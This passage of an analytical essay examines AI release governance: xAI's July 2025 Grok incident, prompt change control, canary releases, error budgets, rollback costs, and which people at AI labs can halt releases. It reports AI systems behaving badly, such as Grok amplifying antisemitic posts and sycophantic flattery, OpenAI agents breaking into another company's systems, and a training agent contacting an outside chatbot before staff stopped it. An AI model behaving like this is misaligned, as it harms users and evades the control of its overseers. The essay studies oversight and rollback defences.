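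| 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X |
| 8 July, night | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line |
| 11 July, night | xAI apologizes and turns the bot back on |

The update was live for about 16 hours. xAI then deleted the old instructions, reorganized the surrounding code, and tested the bot by simulating the posts that had provoked its worst replies. The bot was off X for about three days, much longer than either earlier fault had lasted.

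### Which instructions were to blame?

xAI's engineers looked for the cause through ablations, experiments in which they remove parts of the instructions to see whether the behavior goes away. They blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. Musk had put it more briefly on 9 July, when he called Grok "too eager to please". By this account, the July fault was a form of sycophancy, although the bot was agreeing with extremists instead of praising business plans.

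A second possible cause is a line in the prompt xAI published on 6 July, which told Grok that it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI removed this line on the night of the shutdown, so someone there probably suspected it, but the company later blamed other lines. The software developer Simon Willison checked the published history and found no trace of the text about offending people (Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). If xAI's explanation is right, it had not published the instructions that caused Grok's behavior.

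The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok using each historical version of its published prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the May prompt, but with the July prompt it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions. The published prompts therefore changed Grok's political answers without the deprecated code, but the test doesn't show that they would have produced praise for Hitler.

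The timing favors xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came within hours of the code update and about two days after the new line appeared on GitHub. However, xAI updated that page by hand, so the line may have gone live on a different date. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a programmer who dated the change to 7 July. The two sets of instructions may also have reinforced each other, like the reward signals in OpenAI's April update.

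### Why the May reforms did not stop it

Publishing the prompts let users and reporters connect Grok's rightward shift with the new prompt hours before xAI switched off the bot. But people outside the company couldn't block a change, and they could see only the text that xAI chose to upload.

The review rule covered employees who edit the prompt. xAI said the July change was a code update that altered the prompt as a side effect, so the rule could easily have missed it. This resembles the "flag flips" that escaped Google's launch reviews, though nothing suggests anyone at xAI was avoiding review on purpose. Either the reviewers approved the line about politically incorrect claims or the rule did not cover it.

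xAI says it runs evaluations before it releases changes to the bot, including tests against the kinds of people who use X. It did not explain how the July update got past them. In their letter, the members of Congress asked whether testing had shown any signs of antisemitism before the update and what checks xAI had actually introduced after May.

The monitoring team was the reform meant for this situation. xAI's staff noticed the bad replies in the morning but took at least three hours to disable the bot. xAI says it "immediately began investigating", whereas Google advises rolling back first. xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for disabling the bot. In its account, it does not mention a number of bad posts at which staff had to act.

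A rule to switch off the bot after one confirmed post praising Hitler would have let staff act before they understood the cause. Following the rule would have caused little disruption, because xAI could have kept its other Grok services running, as it did when it eventually switched off the bot.

### Change control for a prompt

Change control means that nobody can alter a system without a record, a review and a test. For a system prompt, it should cover all the instructions the model receives, however many files and programs contribute to them.

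The company could enforce this with a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. The company would store the fingerprint of each approved set of instructions. Just before a request reaches the model, the software would compute the fingerprint of the instructions and compare it with the approved ones. If none matched, it would use the last approved version and alert the staff. The fingerprint would have to exclude the user's post and anything else that varies between requests.

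This check would have caught the May edit, which bypassed the reviewers, and the July instructions, which seem to have been added by accident. It would have caught the February edit only if Babuschkin is right that nobody had approved it. It would not have caught the line xAI published on 6 July if the company had approved it.

Approved prompts therefore still need behavioral testing. The Times's method would work as a release check. Before a change goes live, engineers can run a few dozen fixed questions with the old and new prompts and compare the answers. The tests would also need to include hostile threads, because the July fault appeared when Grok was replying to extremists.

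The next safeguard is a canary, a stage at which only some users get a change. xAI's description of its release process includes tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, but no canary. If xAI had sent the July update to 2% of threads, then at the rate in the letter to Congress, Grok would have repeated the antisemitic trope about twice an hour instead of 100 times. If those posts came at random, the chance of at least one would have been 86% in the first hour and 98% within two. A judge that graded every canary reply and a rule to stop after one confirmed case could have ended the release that night.

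The real figure would probably have been lower at first. The 100 posts came during the worst hour, and neo-Nazi accounts that goaded the bot generated part of the volume, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A small canary would attract fewer of those accounts. xAI would also have to keep each thread on one version, as in any chatbot canary.

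Without a canary, xAI depended on its users to notice problems, as they did in February and May. In July the company thanked them for helping to identify the problem, according to The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). Users could spot these problems because Grok posts in public, where strangers can compare its replies. In a private chatbot, each person sees only their own conversation and may take a strange answer for an accident, so companies that run private chatbots should expect slower warnings than xAI got.

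### Who decides what counts as a fault

In June, Musk objected to an answer in which Grok said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been "more frequent and deadly". He called the answer a "major fail" and "objectively false", although The Decoder notes that several studies support the claim that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. Less than three weeks later, xAI had rewritten Grok's prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez cautions that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes, but the sequence is consistent with xAI treating its owner's objection as evidence of a defect.

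An error budget can't work if the people who edit the prompt also decide afterward which answers are wrong, because they can count an accurate answer as a failure and the edit that suppresses it as a repair. People would disagree about whether the Times's results showed a regression or an improvement. xAI would have to write down in advance how Grok should answer disputed political questions, for example by requiring that its claims match the sources it cites. It would also need someone other than the prompt's editors to grade a sample of its answers.

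After the February reversal, Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should", because the prompts were open and users had found the line. If a bad edit counts as a success whenever users catch it, the company has no reason to build a check that would catch it earlier. Three months later, another employee got around the review.

### Going back to a version that works

Reversing a prompt change helps only if the earlier version was sound, and for much of July 2025 it is hard to say which version of Grok's prompt was. xAI added the permission for politically incorrect claims on 6 July and removed it on 8 July. The revised prompt that followed xAI's apology restored the permission but required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. On 15 July, xAI brought back an earlier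 prompt that also allowed such answers. Some of these prompts may have belonged to different versions of Grok, because xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July.

The instructions that xAI called deprecated also included the lines about extreme skepticism and mainstream authority from the prompt it had published in May, so restoring the May prompt after the July posts would have put some of the same text back. It is safer to keep a designated fallback prompt that has passed the behavioral tests and run for several weeks without trouble, and to return to that instead of the previous version. If no such prompt exists, the company has to switch the feature off, as xAI did.

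Even a good fallback can't remove what a faulty version has already published. After Grok 4's launch, when users asked for its surname, it answered "MechaHitler". xAI explained on 15 July that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found the viral meme about its predecessor's posts (Willison (2025)). xAI fixed this by changing the prompt again. Quick fixes like this need the same tests as any other release.

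### Prompt publication since then

In the summer of 2025, xAI was more open about its prompts than its largest competitors. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, found no such transparency at OpenAI or Google DeepMind that July. By November, according to the institute's next edition, xAI's published prompts included those for the @grok bot and the Grok 3 and Grok 4 chatbots, as well as the text it inserts before outside developers' requests.

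As of September 2026, xAI had not updated its collection of published prompts on GitHub since 18 November 2025, although it was still updating other projects there. The company has probably stopped publishing its changes, since it rewrote its prompt several times in July 2025 alone and is unlikely to have made no edits since November.

Something similar seems to have happened to Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that it had apparently not updated any articles since 24 April, and that xAI had told no one. In July 2025, Willison had recommended that xAI automatically publish each new prompt when it goes live. If xAI had done so, an old date on the published prompt would show that the live prompt had not changed.

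## Should rollback be automatic, and what does it cost?

Many online services use software that watches an alarm during a release and automatically restores the previous version if the alarm goes off. This works when the signal is reliable and restoring the previous version takes little time and hardware. With a chatbot, the signal is often a judge's opinion of a sample of replies, and restoring an older model takes more time and hardware than restoring older code.

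### How an automatic trigger works

The simplest alarm goes off whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches the limit. Google shows that this is far too sensitive, because a service with a 99.9% objective could raise 144 alarms a day, one every ten minutes, and still meet its objective for the month. Google therefore bases its alarms on how much of the error budget a problem has used.

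Google's engineers recommend calling someone at once when a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in one hour. A burn rate of 1 uses 1/720 of the budget each hour, because 30 days contain 720 hours, so using 2% in an hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. With a 99.9% objective, that means 1.44% of requests are failing. A second alarm goes off at a burn rate of 6 over six hours, which uses 5% of the budget. A burn rate of 1 over three days only creates a task for working hours.

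Each alarm also checks a shorter window, one-twelfth as long, and goes off only if the burn rate is too high in both windows. The one-hour window rules out brief glitches, because five minutes at a burn rate of 14.4 use only about 0.17% of the budget. The five-minute window rules out problems that have already ended. In Google's example, where 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, the combined alarm stops five minutes after the failures end, while an alarm with only the one-hour window would continue for up to an hour. If rollback is automatic, an alarm that is still on after engineers have fixed a fault could make the software undo the fix.

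In comments to a US standards agency, AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud computing business, reprinted an article by its engineer Clare Liguori on how it connects alarms to rollback. A change first reaches a single machine or a small share of requests, typically 10% at most in any region, and then spreads region by region. If an alarm for errors, slow responses or overloaded machines goes off, the software restores the previous package, often before the engineer on call has started to look. The software waits at least an hour after the first stage and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. It can also wait for a minimum number of requests, so that low traffic doesn't hide a fault. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach everyone.

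Amazon lets software stop a release, but a team that wants to shorten the waits for an urgent fix needs a review by some of the company's most senior engineers. Amazon also avoids starting releases at night and on weekends, and many teams avoid Fridays, because people respond more slowly at those times. OpenAI finished rolling out the update that made its model flatter users on a Friday, and xAI changed Grok's code at about 11 PM.

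Google's alarm thresholds don't suit most behavioral budgets. If the objective is that 95% of replies are good enough, a burn rate of 14.4 means 72% of replies are bad. With a 90% objective, an alarm set at that rate could never go off, as Google notes. In the earlier example of a release that raises the share of poor replies from 4% to 8%, only the three-day alarm would go off, about 18 hours after a full release. A direct comparison with the old version therefore remains the better trigger for common faults.

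Burn-rate alarms suit rare harms better, but they need a lot of grading. With a 99.99% objective, a burn rate of 14.4 means 1.44 bad replies per 1,000. To expect even ten bad replies in each five-minute window, the company would have to grade about 7,000 replies per window, or two million a day.

### What it takes to bring back an older model

An old model is cheap to store but expensive to run. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and called this a "small and low-cost first step". Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

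A company that kept a complete second set of servers running the old version could switch everyone back almost immediately, at about twice the hardware cost. Without a second set, a company has to convert its servers in batches while the rest carry all the traffic. Amazon typically replaces up to a third of a service's machines at a time because it has enough spare capacity to lose a whole data center zone. A company whose AI chips are nearly fully used can spare far fewer. If it can convert 5% of its servers at a time and each batch takes an hour to load and check, the rollback takes 20 hours. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours, but the company published nothing about its hardware, so this is only evidence that a day is plausible.

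A cheaper arrangement is to keep the old version running on a small part of the hardware, which a company must do anyway if it holds back a group of users for comparison. If a tenth of its capacity ran the old version, the company could immediately move a tenth of its traffic there, such as conversations about health, and convert the remaining servers over the following day.

Editing the system prompt is faster still, and OpenAI did this in April 2025 before its full rollback. But a patch to ChatGPT's prompt doesn't help outside developers who run the same weights with their own prompts. It also creates a prompt and model combination that nobody has tested for long.

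One line in a prompt can make a model perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line, added in April 2026, that told the company's programming assistant to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. A company that patches a prompt should remove the patch once the rollback is complete, because engineers wrote it for the faulty model and it may make the restored one worse.

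Stored data is another obstacle to rollback. Amazon's sample checklist for reviewers includes whether a change can be rolled back without problems, and its engineers test whether new code writes data that the old code can't read. A chatbot's old model, by contrast, can read everything the faulty one wrote and may treat it as true. Suppose the faulty version saved a note that a user's plan to quit her job is excellent. The restored model will see that note in every new conversation. The company could label each saved memory with the version that wrote it and, after a rollback, rebuild the faulty version's memories from the user's own messages. Deleting them would be easier but would erase facts that the user wanted the chatbot to remember.

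### Anthropic's quality problems of August and September 2025

An automatic trigger can act only on measured faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of worse answers from the company's models to three separate faults in the systems that run them. The models' weights had not changed.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
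| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix began on 4 September and reached all platforms by 18 September |
| Stray characters appeared, such as Thai in an English reply | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| The code that picks the next word sometimes dropped the likeliest one | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

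The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the programming assistant, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got many bad replies while others saw nothing wrong.

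Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and small canary groups. It says the tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Users began complaining in early August, but the company didn't start investigating until late that month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

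A simpler indicator could have helped more than a better judge of replies. Software can count how many requests reach the wrong kind of server without judging any reply. With an objective of 99.9% correct routing, the original misrouting rate of 0.8% is a burn rate of 8, and Google's six-hour alarm would have gone off after about four and a half hours. Software can also easily detect stray characters, and Anthropic has since added tests for them to its release process.

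The episode also supports rolling back before finding the cause. If Anthropic had reversed the traffic change on 29 August, the share of misrouted requests would probably have fallen back toward 0.8%, even though the underlying fault had been there since 5 August. But the other two faults would have remained, so complaints would have continued and engineers might have wrongly concluded that the traffic change was harmless.

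The third fault shows that the previous version can have faults too. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most likely word. The August code was supposed to fix the cause, so engineers removed the workaround, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. Rolling back therefore restored code with a known defect and a patch over it. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of choosing words and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

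Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. In March and April 2026, Claude Code got worse again after three other changes, including the length limit. The changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, and at first neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. In the longest-lasting one, Anthropic reduced how much the assistant reasoned by default to shorten long waits, knowing that its tests showed slightly lower performance. It reversed this when users said they preferred better answers. A threshold could have flagged the lower scores, but someone still had to decide whether the shorter waits justified them.

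### What users lose when a model disappears

A rollback takes away a version that some people have started to rely on. Users reacted strongly to a similar loss in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. After paying customers protested, OpenAI gave them the old model back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Information Age (2025) reports that Altman called "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows" a mistake. Some of the anger had another cause. The system that chose a model for each question had broken, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

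Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 13% described work that depended on GPT-4o, and about 27% an emotional attachment to it. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around them. Lai concludes that removing users' choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest slogan, so they are weak evidence of how many users minded. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that 15.3% of the posts it could classify concerned how the company had handled the dispute and communicated about it.

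OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice, though outside developers kept their access. It said newer models had gained some of the warmth people missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying customers, so the share among people who could choose it was presumably higher. Some users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

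A company can't give two weeks' notice before withdrawing a dangerous model, but it can explain the withdrawal the same day. If the fault is merely annoying, the company can keep the withdrawn version available for a while to people who ask for it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar option for organizations to keep some older models during a limited transition. But user demand is a poor guide to which version is safe. GPT-4o was also the model in most of the harmful conversations that Moore and colleagues collected.

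For businesses that build on a model, a rollback is another update they didn't choose. If a customer has just rewritten its prompts to suit the new version, going back may break its product a second time. Chishti and colleagues advise customers to prepare a fallback and to retest after any change in the model's behavior. Customers can retest after a rollback only if the provider tells them about it.

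### Weighing automatic against human-approved rollback

The choice depends on how often the alarm is right and what each mistake costs. Suppose a company makes 50 releases a year, five of them bad. Its test catches 80% of bad releases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It will raise about four correct alarms and 2.25 false ones, so 64% of its alarms will be correct. Suppose also that a bad release causes 1,000 extra harmful replies an hour and that people take five hours to decide. Waiting then costs 5,000 harmful replies whenever the alarm is correct. Automatic rollback is better if

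0.64 × 5,000 > 0.36 × cost of a needless rollback,

that is, if a needless rollback does less damage than about 8,900 harmful replies.

A needless rollback in a small canary does little harm beyond delaying the release, because the old version is still running for everyone else and few people have got used to the new one. The same false alarm three months after a full release could disrupt thousands of customers and occupy the hardware for a day. Software should therefore be allowed to roll back a canary automatically, but a person should normally approve withdrawing an established model.

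Automatic rollback also helps only if the previous version is better. That is nearly always true when a server starts crashing, but a new model can be better in one respect and worse in another. Before a release, the company should run the old version through the same tests and record which faults rolling back would not fix.

Attackers could deliberately trip an automatic trigger. If the alarm samples all traffic, the difficulty depends on the size of the service. With a threshold of 1.44%, an attacker would have to provoke about 600,000 harmful replies in an hour on a service that sends a billion replies a day, but only six on one that sends 10,000. If the rule is to roll back after one confirmed event, a single person could trigger it at any size. Ratings are even easier to manipulate. The #keep4o protesters wanted an older model back, and they could have forced its return under a rule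 that rolled back after enough thumbs-down ratings.

Counting each account only once makes such attacks harder, as does assigning users to versions at random, since hostile accounts then reach both. Staff can also try the attacker's prompt on both versions, as suggested earlier for severe events, but they need to repeat it perhaps 20 times because answers vary. If the new version fails clearly more often, the attacker has found a real regression.

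People have been slow too. OpenAI watched its April update for two days, and xAI took at least three hours to disable Grok after staff noticed the posts. The following table assigns each kind of signal to software or people, based on how reliable the signal is and how much harm a mistaken rollback would do.

| Signal | Who should start the rollback |
|---|---|
| Failed requests, stray characters, misrouted requests, an unapproved system prompt | Software, at any stage of the release |
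| A canary does clearly worse than the old version on harm, flattery or needless refusals | Software, while few users have the new version |
| The same measures get worse after a full release | A person, with a deadline |
| One confirmed severe event | A person, immediately, after running the prompt on both versions |
| Ratings, complaints, testers' unease, slow counts of harm per user | A person, after an investigation |

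A deadline keeps a rollback from stalling while it waits for approval. When the alarm goes off, the software could stop the release from spreading and give the person on duty one hour to cancel the rollback, with written reasons. If nobody answers, the rollback begins. The company would have to rehearse this to check that the old version still works with the current code, especially if a rollback takes a day to complete.

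## Who has the authority to halt or reverse a release?

A rollback threshold has no effect unless someone has the authority to act on it over colleagues' objections. Google has published examples of who holds that authority for its online services. AI companies have also published rules, but these mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people build biological weapons, and rarely cover problems such as a chatbot that flatters its users.

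### Google's escalation rules

*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes four thresholds at which a problem passes to people with more authority. Its example service has a 99.9% objective and normally fails 0.05% of requests, which uses half its error budget. The last column shows when the service reaches each threshold if a faulty release raises the failure rate to 0.15% and nobody can find the cause.

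| Threshold | Trigger | Response | Day reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An automated alert shows that the objective is at risk | Reliability engineers investigate | 5 |
| 2 | The engineers conclude that they need help | They call in the developers | 7 |
| 3 | The service has used its 30-day budget and the cause is unknown | The engineers block releases and ask the developers for more help | 20 |
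| 4 | The service has used its 90-day budget and the cause is unknown | The engineers ask executives to move more staff onto the problem | 60 |

At the third threshold, the reliability engineers block releases themselves. Executives come in only at the fourth.

A service can exceed its error budget and still release changes. In one scenario, another team's bad release makes half of all requests fail for an hour. An hour is 1/720 of 30 days, so the outage affects 0.5 ÷ 720 = 0.069% of the month's requests, or about 70% of the permitted 0.1%. Background errors use another 50%, which puts the service at about 120% of its budget. Releases continue because the other team has found and reversed the faulty change, provided the engineers judge such an outage rare or well guarded against. Tipton and Bramley say the policy deliberately favors development speed. If the same outage had no known cause,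 the engineers would pause new features after a week, normally until the outage dropped out of the 30-day window.

This distinction would lead to more blocked releases for chatbots than for servers, because developers often can't say exactly why a model's behavior changed. OpenAI called its explanation of the April 2025 flattery provisional. Under Google's example, that uncertainty would have been a reason to hold back further personality updates even after the rollback.

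In the table's slow leak, the developers' first fixes go live on day 16 and don't work. By then it is impractical to undo two weeks of daily releases, but the rules don't block new ones until day 20. A company that trains each model from the last one could also lose the chance to reverse a faulty change, so it should let someone order a rollback well before anyone may block new releases.

Thurgood's template is stricter and freezes most releases as soon as a service exceeds its error budget. If the parties disagree about the calculation or about what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. A team may keep building features if miscategorized errors used up the budget without affecting users, but it must work on reliability if miscategorized errors hid real failures. Most disputes about a behavioral budget would also be about miscategorized errors, because the product team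 could argue that the LLM judge had mistaken politeness for flattery. An executive who is also responsible for the launch date would be poorly placed to settle them.

### The silver bullet

Google's engineers also allow exceptions to a freeze, such as when a company has promised a feature for a conference. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, suggest giving product managers a "silver bullet", a very limited right to override a freeze and release a critical feature. The company should treat each use as a failure, and staff should write a postmortem on why it was needed and how to avoid needing it again.

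An override clause is a rule about who may set a threshold aside and on what conditions. It is useful because it leaves a record and discourages exceptions. If OpenAI had had such a clause and a sycophancy threshold in April 2025, its product team could have released the GPT-4o update only by using one of a limited number of overrides and explaining the decision in writing.

However, overriding a behavioral threshold is riskier than overriding Google's release freeze. The freeze follows past failures of the whole service, so the feature that a product manager pushes through may be sound. Overriding a failed sycophancy test would send the faulty model itself to users. A company could reasonably allow an override for a small rise in needless refusals, but not for a model that encourages suicidal users.

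Hilton and colleagues regard even the freeze as a last resort. If developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and cause a burst of failures when releases resume, which Google has seen in the weeks after holiday freezes. They suggest milder steps first, such as raising the share of time spent on reliability from 5% to 50% until the service recovers.

### Why Google's reliability engineers can refuse

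Reliability engineers at Google can bargain with a cap on their operational work as well as the right to block a release. Operational work, such as answering alarms, can take up at most 50% of their time. According to O'Reilly's excerpt from Google's handbook, any excess goes back to the product developers, who have to take on bug reports and join the rota for answering alarms, so developers who ship unreliable software get more of the work it creates.

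The engineers can also stop supporting a service altogether. Hilton (2017), in *Making the most of an SRE service takeover*, calls this "handing back the pager" and describes it as the nuclear option. In his example, a service that used to raise 20 to 30 alarms a week now raises 100. The reliability team presents the figures, and the developers must choose one of four options instead of continuing as before. They can slow their changes, make the alarms less sensitive, give up support for two other services, or give up support for this one.

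The threat to withdraw support works because developers want it. By design, more teams request it than Google's reliability engineers can serve, according to Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*. Google's *SRE Engagement Model* describes a reliability organization with its own leads, parallel to the product groups. In a checklist for companies adopting the method, Google Cloud recommends separate reporting lines up to senior vice president level to prevent conflicts of interest, and lists this among the desirable features that most companies don't have.

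This independence still depends on company leadership. Google's *SRE Team Lifecycles* says that following an error budget policy requires leadership's agreement. Tipton and Bramley present their thresholds only as an example and expect real teams to structure theirs differently.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews reports on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

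Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board may reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could also delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved.

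The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the directors' position by obtaining 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over the restructuring. When directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement of October 2025, the committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. In principle, then, the committee could stop a model for sycophancy. But a board committee meets occasionally and relies on what management tells it, so it is poorly placed to act during a weekend like the one in April 2025.

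The advisory group's remit is much narrower. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the same revision because it didn't fit these criteria. An update to an existing model falls under the framework mainly if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability or makes earlier safety reports out of date. OpenAI published these rules on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began to release the flattering GPT-4o update. The update changed the model's personality far more than its capabilities, so the group probably had no part in the decision under these rules.

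OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) comes closer to covering everyday model behavior but doesn't quite do so. It explains how the company meets its legal duties and lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. It defines this risk mainly through organized campaigns, such as election interference, and calls its approach exploratory. Its incident response plan is broad in scope, and a complaint from a user or an employee can start an investigation. Response teams can then act to contain the problem, but the framework doesn't specify who may order a rollback.

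OpenAI has been changing these arrangements since a group of its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. In August it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains.

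OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions. The group also has the final say when staff disagree about whether to disclose a safety incident. It therefore has more authority over disclosing incidents than over releasing models.

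日本時事新聞 also reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this shortens only the time between the order and the stop. On 20 September, monitoring software detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

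### The other laboratories

Other companies divide the roles differently. The table uses 2025 versions of their frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so some details may have changed.

| Framework | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Is ordinary behavior covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board | No |
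| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | No |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Staff who assess the model | Company councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Not specified | Only manipulation that could cause severe harm |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | No |
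| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | Staff named as "risk owners" | Not specified | Not specified | Partly, through a limit on lying |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group because the 2025 version of the policy gave the officer a share in the final decision. But the officer was not independent in the way Google's reliability engineers are. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to a co-founder who was also its chief science officer.

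Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The trust can't directly halt a release, but it influences releases by choosing directors. That could change the company's priorities over years, but it is too slow to reverse a bad update within days.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, doesn't copy the company's reliability rules. Its framework gives approval to councils of senior staff, and its published text includes no equivalent of the reliability engineers' right to block releases at a set threshold. Those engineers may well be able to stop a release of Gemini, Google's chatbot, that crashes servers, but a release that flatters users wouldn't change the indicators they monitor.

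xAI's framework has the closest thing to an error budget for ordinary behavior. It requires a model to lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when put under pressure. The limit is very loose, and lying differs from flattery. It is still a number fixed before release on a fault that a normal user could encounter. The framework also says that xAI may shut a system down completely in an emergency, but doesn't name a person with the authority to do it.

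### Whether safety staff have a comparable power

None of these documents gives safety staff below executive level the power to block a release on their own. The nearest example is a halt that OpenAI's executives imposed in August 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with affected work until it met new security requirements. This works like a freeze, since it ends when the work meets a standard rather than on a set date. But the order concerned dangerous capabilities and came from the top of the company.

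Google's reliability engineers can also stop supporting a service, which leaves its developers to handle the alarms themselves. Safety staff couldn't make much use of this tactic. If they stopped supporting a chatbot that flatters users, no alarms would go off and the chatbot would keep answering. Its developers would have more time and face less criticism. Safety teams can withhold something developers need only if the company requires their approval for release.

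A signature rule would need limits, since staff who can block any release can also delay harmless updates. The company could restrict the veto to cases where a model fails a threshold that both sides agreed on beforehand. It could let product managers override the veto a fixed number of times a year, except in cases of severe harm, and report each override to the board committee. The person who signs should not report to the head of the product, and their pay should not depend on the product's growth.

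Smaller companies may not have enough staff to separate these roles. They can still give one person outside the product team the right to start a rollback, and require the chief executive to put any reversal of that decision in writing.

### What governments can compel

The European Commission has the broadest power over a released model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

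It is less clear whether the Commission could use these powers against sycophancy. The act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, so evidence that a model was worsening delusions in many users might qualify, but excessive praise for business plans almost certainly wouldn't. The company's documents also matter, because the Commission will start from the risks a company has assessed. OpenAI's documents describe manipulation as a matter of influence campaigns, though they promise regulators an updated report after a serious incident.

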